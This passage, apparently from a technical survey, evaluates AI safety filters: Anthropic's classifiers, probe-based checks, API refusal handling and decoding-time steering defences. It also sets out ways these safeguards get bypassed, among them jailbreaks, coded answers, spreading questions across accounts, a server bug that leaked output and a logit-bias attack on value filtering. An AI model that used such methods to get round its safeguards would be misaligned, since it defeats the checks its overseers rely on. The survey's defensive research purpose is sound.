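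The prototype was too strict for real use, so this test shows how well a very cautious classifier can resist human attackers. The later version refused far less but was tested only against automated attacks. Its 0.38-point refusal figure amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations, and sampling error alone could move it by nearly 0.2 points either way. False alarms were more common on chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

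In one report, an attack seemed at first to succeed on every question. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a server error sent up to 128 more tokens after each flag. An operator therefore has to test both the classifier and the mechanism that stops the output.

Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's effect on a sample of the prompts people had written to attack the prototype. With safety training alone, the model gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

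### A cheaper successor

The output classifier in Anthropic's first system read the answer without the prompt, so an answer in coded language could look harmless. Anthropic's January 2026 system fixes this. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then the answer together with the prompt. It worked well enough that the system no longer needed a separate output classifier, but it used 50% more compute than the old pair.

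To reduce compute, the system at first used a smaller classifier, about a third the size of the main one, to read all traffic and pass roughly 10% of it to the main classifier. If running the main classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together take 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43.

The final version uses a linear probe instead. A probe multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights to get a score. The model already computes these activations as it generates text, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that probing a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

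Temperature and biases act only after the model has produced its activations, so they don't change a probe's score for a given text.

The probe checks every answer and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either alone.

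| System | Compute for the check, relative to the old system | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

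In these tests, a serious weakness means an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found an attack on the last system that got answers to all eight, in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the two-classifier version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

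The reduction in compute is far larger than any plausible measurement error, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average. If discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the test questions and rewards changed over time.

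Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own table gives 0.073% for the older design, and comparing against that figure is fairer and shows a much smaller improvement. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. It would have refused one query in 2,000, including any that deserved a refusal.

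An overhead of 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8% of the model's compute. *Exstill* reports a similar estimate from Anthropic of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

People who run open models can use the same approach. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a downloadable classifier, built on a small model (0.8 billion parameters), that scores every prefix of an answer in a single pass. The previous version had to write out a label, which would have been too slow to repeat after each token. The new version's definition of unsafe includes answers that refuse first and then comply, which a check for refusal phrases would let through.

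### What Anthropic documents about its current models

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* says that Constitutional Classifiers monitor the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists safety classifiers on the newer models Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. This guide explains what callers see when a classifier intervenes but not how Anthropic built the classifiers, so the test results above may not apply to these models.

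When a classifier stops an answer, the API returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". Harmless work can also trigger the classifiers, as Anthropic acknowledges for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Callers don't appear to have a way to opt out. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* marks the feature "Always on", and both guides explain how to retry a refused request rather than how to avoid the check. This control is much stronger than a guardrail that runs only when the caller names it in the request.

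The caller can still choose the model. A request that Claude Opus 5 refuses in the cyber category can fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability and publishes a list of permitted fallback models, so the caller chooses within limits that Anthropic controls. This arrangement depends on Anthropic correctly judging that the older model is safe enough to answer.

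A refusal can arrive after the model has generated part of an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but a streaming application may already have shown it to the user. If the caller has set up a fallback model, that model continues a streamed answer from the partial text. Without streaming, the API omits the partial text and the fallback model starts over.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that a classifier refuses before any output, including those in the biology category. This makes resending a question more expensive, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get past its safeguards. The charge applies only to categories where Anthropic measures few false alarms, so honest users should rarely pay for a request refused by mistake.

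### Defences that change how the server chooses tokens

A classifier that stops an answer partway leaves the user with a fragment. Some defences instead steer the model towards a safe answer, but steering, unlike stopping, happens in a part of the process that callers can influence.

SafeDecoding (Xu et al., 2024) is an early example. During sampling, it compares the model's token probabilities with those of a "safety expert" model and boosts tokens to which the expert assigns a much higher probability, such as the start of a refusal.

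*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) used SafeDecoding as a comparison. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, SafeDecoding let through 7.4% of the unsafe prompts but refused 62.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers were testing a competing method and may not have tuned SafeDecoding as carefully as their own.

**Gradient-Controlled Decoding**, Chiniya and colleagues' own method from April 2026, first checks whether a prompt is unsafe. The server calculates a gradient for each of the replies "Sure" and "Sorry", which records how each of the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. It then compares the two gradients with stored gradients from 20 reference prompts, ten safe and ten unsafe, and flags the prompt only if both resemble those of the unsafe examples.

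When a detector flags a prompt, the server writes the first words of the response itself, such as "Sorry, I can't", and the model continues from there. The server doesn't sample these words, so no temperature or bias setting can change them. An opening strongly shapes what follows, so the rest will usually be a refusal too. But the model still samples the rest, so those settings can still affect it. If the detector misses the prompt, the model samples the whole response.

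The table compares the detector with GradSafe, an earlier one that uses only "Sure".

| Test set | Unsafe prompts missed by GradSafe | Unsafe prompts missed by the new method | Harmless prompts flagged by GradSafe | Harmless prompts flagged by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 33.6% | 27.3% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| XSTest | 5.0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| AdvBench | 0.8% | 0.2% | No harmless prompts | No harmless prompts |

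According to the paper's summary, the method raises 52% fewer false alarms at a comparable detection rate. That figure matches only the results on XSTest, where the method also missed nearly twice as many unsafe prompts. On ToxicChat, false alarms rose.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Chiniya and colleagues describe the results as averages over Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 2 7B, but the XSTest row matches the figures for Llama 2 alone in their per-model breakdown. That breakdown also gives false alarm rates on ToxicChat of 7.4% to 15.2% for five models, well above the 2.5% average.

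The method delayed the first token by 13 to 18 milliseconds, or 15% to 18%, and calculating gradients takes extra memory.

**Value-filtered decoding.** *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks each token before the server accepts it. The value of a text is the probability that the answer will end up safe, given the text so far. A small network estimates this value from the model's internal state. The server draws a token and keeps it if the value of the extended text is at least a threshold *c*. Otherwise, it tries other candidates, up to 40 in total.

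Earlier methods, such as controlled decoding, make safe tokens more likely in proportion to exp(λ × value), which is the same as adding a logit bias of λ × value. The new filter instead works like a mask. Suppose the book club's model has written "The murderer was the" and has three candidates for the next token. The numbers are invented, with λ = 2 and *c* = 0.5.

| Next token | Original probability | Value | With the bias | With the filter |
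|---|---|---|---|---|
| " gardener" | 60% | 0.05 | 21% | 0% |
| " last" | 30% | 0.90 | 58% | 75% |
| " subject" | 10% | 0.95 | 21% | 25% |

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often the filter disturbs answers that would have been safe anyway. Take a prompt for which 90% of answers are safe, and a threshold of 0.3. Whenever an answer's value falls below 0.3, it has at least a 70% chance of ending up unsafe. Only 10% of answers are unsafe, so the value can fall that low in at most 10/0.7 = 14.3% of answers. At most 30% of those end up safe, which is 4.3% of all answers and 4.8% of the safe ones. The general formula, for a prompt whose answers are safe with probability *p*, is

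share of safe answers disturbed ≤ c(1 − p) / ((1 − c)p)

This proof requires exact values, but the network only estimates them. Einbinder and colleagues therefore test thresholds on a separate set of safe answers and use the highest one that disturbs no more than a chosen share of those answers.

The tests used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Gemma 4 model. The table shows how that choice affected the share of harmless answers on two sets of prompts. Without the filter, the shares were 84% and 86%.

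| Safe answers the filter may disturb | Harmless answers, HH-RLHF | Harmless answers, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 92.5% |

Each figure has a standard error of about two points. The filter made no measurable difference at its weakest setting, and it produced clear gains only when it could alter a large share of safe answers. It still changed the wording less than the other methods, which altered every answer.

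The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the training examples and judged the results, so the filter may partly have learned how that model judges. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 91.4% of 280 examples. In three of the six examples in the paper, a safe answer became unsafe after the filter changed a token.

Steering with the value network ran at a similar speed to the other steering methods. Training the network used up to 120,000 sample answers per set of prompts.

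### None of these tests gave the caller control

Neither Chiniya and colleagues nor Einbinder and colleagues report a test in which the caller also set the temperature or logit biases. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* includes ordinary greedy, top-k and top-p decoding as alternatives to its method, but it doesn't vary the caller's settings while the method runs or in its comparison run of SafeDecoding. Einbinder and colleagues vary the threshold and the number of candidates. The tests of refusal-gated decoding vary the temperature but not the logit biases.

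The gap matters most for value-filtered decoding, because when every candidate falls below the threshold, the server accepts the one with the highest value. In the book club example, the chance of drawing " gardener" 40 times in a row is about one in a billion. If the server applied a caller's bias of +5 before drawing, " gardener" would have a probability of 99.6%. All 40 draws would then be " gardener" 84% of the time, and the server would have to accept it. An operator could prevent this by drawing candidates from the original logits, or by ending the answer when no candidate passes.

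| Defence | Where it runs | What it depends on | Measured benefit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, later 2025 version | On the prompt and the streaming answer | Classifiers trained for a particular danger | Blocked 95% of generated attacks, up from 14% | 23.7% more compute, 0.38 points more refusals |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | On the model's activations and the exchange | A probe fitted to the guarded model, plus a classifier | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | About 1% more compute, 0.05% of queries refused |
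| SafeDecoding, as Chiniya and colleagues ran it | In the choice of tokens | A second model trained for safety | Missed 7.4% of unsafe ToxicChat prompts | Refused 62.9% of harmless ones |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | On the prompt, then on the first words of the answer | Access to the weights and 20 reference prompts | Missed 27.3% of unsafe ToxicChat prompts, compared with GradSafe's 33.6% | About 15 milliseconds, false alarms on 2.5% of harmless prompts |
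| Value-filtered decoding | On every token | A trained estimate of how safe the answer will be | Harmless answers on HH-RLHF rose from 84% to 93.5% | May disturb up to 45% of safe answers at that setting |

The researchers used different attacks, models and definitions of harm, so readers can't use the percentages to rank the defences. The evidence is strongest for the classifiers, because people spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. A classifier also ends the answer when it detects harm, whereas the steering methods let the model keep writing, and the caller's settings can still influence which tokens it writes.

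### What theory says about filters

Two theoretical papers argue that no filter can be complete, on different assumptions.

Glukhov and co-authors argued in 2023 that filtering by meaning is undecidable in general, so no procedure can always give the right answer. Their reason is that language models can write programs, and no procedure can predict the behaviour of every possible program. The argument depends on programs having no limits on time or memory and on the filter never being wrong. A real filter can refuse any program it can't assess, though it will then block some harmless ones.

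Their other arguments apply to ordinary chatbots. If a model can disguise its answer by a reversible rule that the user knows, a filter that processes only the disguised text may be unable to recognize it. Checking the whole exchange helps if the rule appears there. Harmless answers can also add up to a forbidden one. A book club member could ask about each character's alibi and work out who has none. No single answer is a spoiler, so the filter would have to check the questions together, even if the member spread them over several accounts.

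Ball and co-authors (2025) consider a filter with less computing power than the model it guards. They show, using standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, that some models would respond to harmful prompts that no such filter could tell from harmless ones. Such a prompt is like a locked box that takes an hour to open. A guard with one minute per box has to let it through or turn away every box, but the recipient has time to open it. They also describe a setting in which filtering the output is just as hard.

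The result proves that such models can exist, but not that every current model is one. Providers have a strong reason to use small filters, since a check as large as the model could double the cost. The probe in Anthropic's newer system only partly fits the assumption, because it reads the model's own activations instead of checking the text from outside.

Neither argument shows how often filters fail in practice or how much work an attacker needs. Their defenders reply that filters are worthwhile if they catch common cases and make other attacks harder, even if some succeed, and there is evidence for this. Finding an attack that got the model to answer every test question took 27 hours on average against Anthropic's older classifiers, and the only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Disguising the text also made the model less capable. Two such attacks lowered Claude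 Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

A check that fails on some questions can also protect against a project that needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with their most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project had ten steps and each had a 60% chance of a detailed answer, an attacker would get detailed answers to all ten only 0.6% of the time. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't tell which answers are incomplete. An expert could tell, and would ask again about only those steps.
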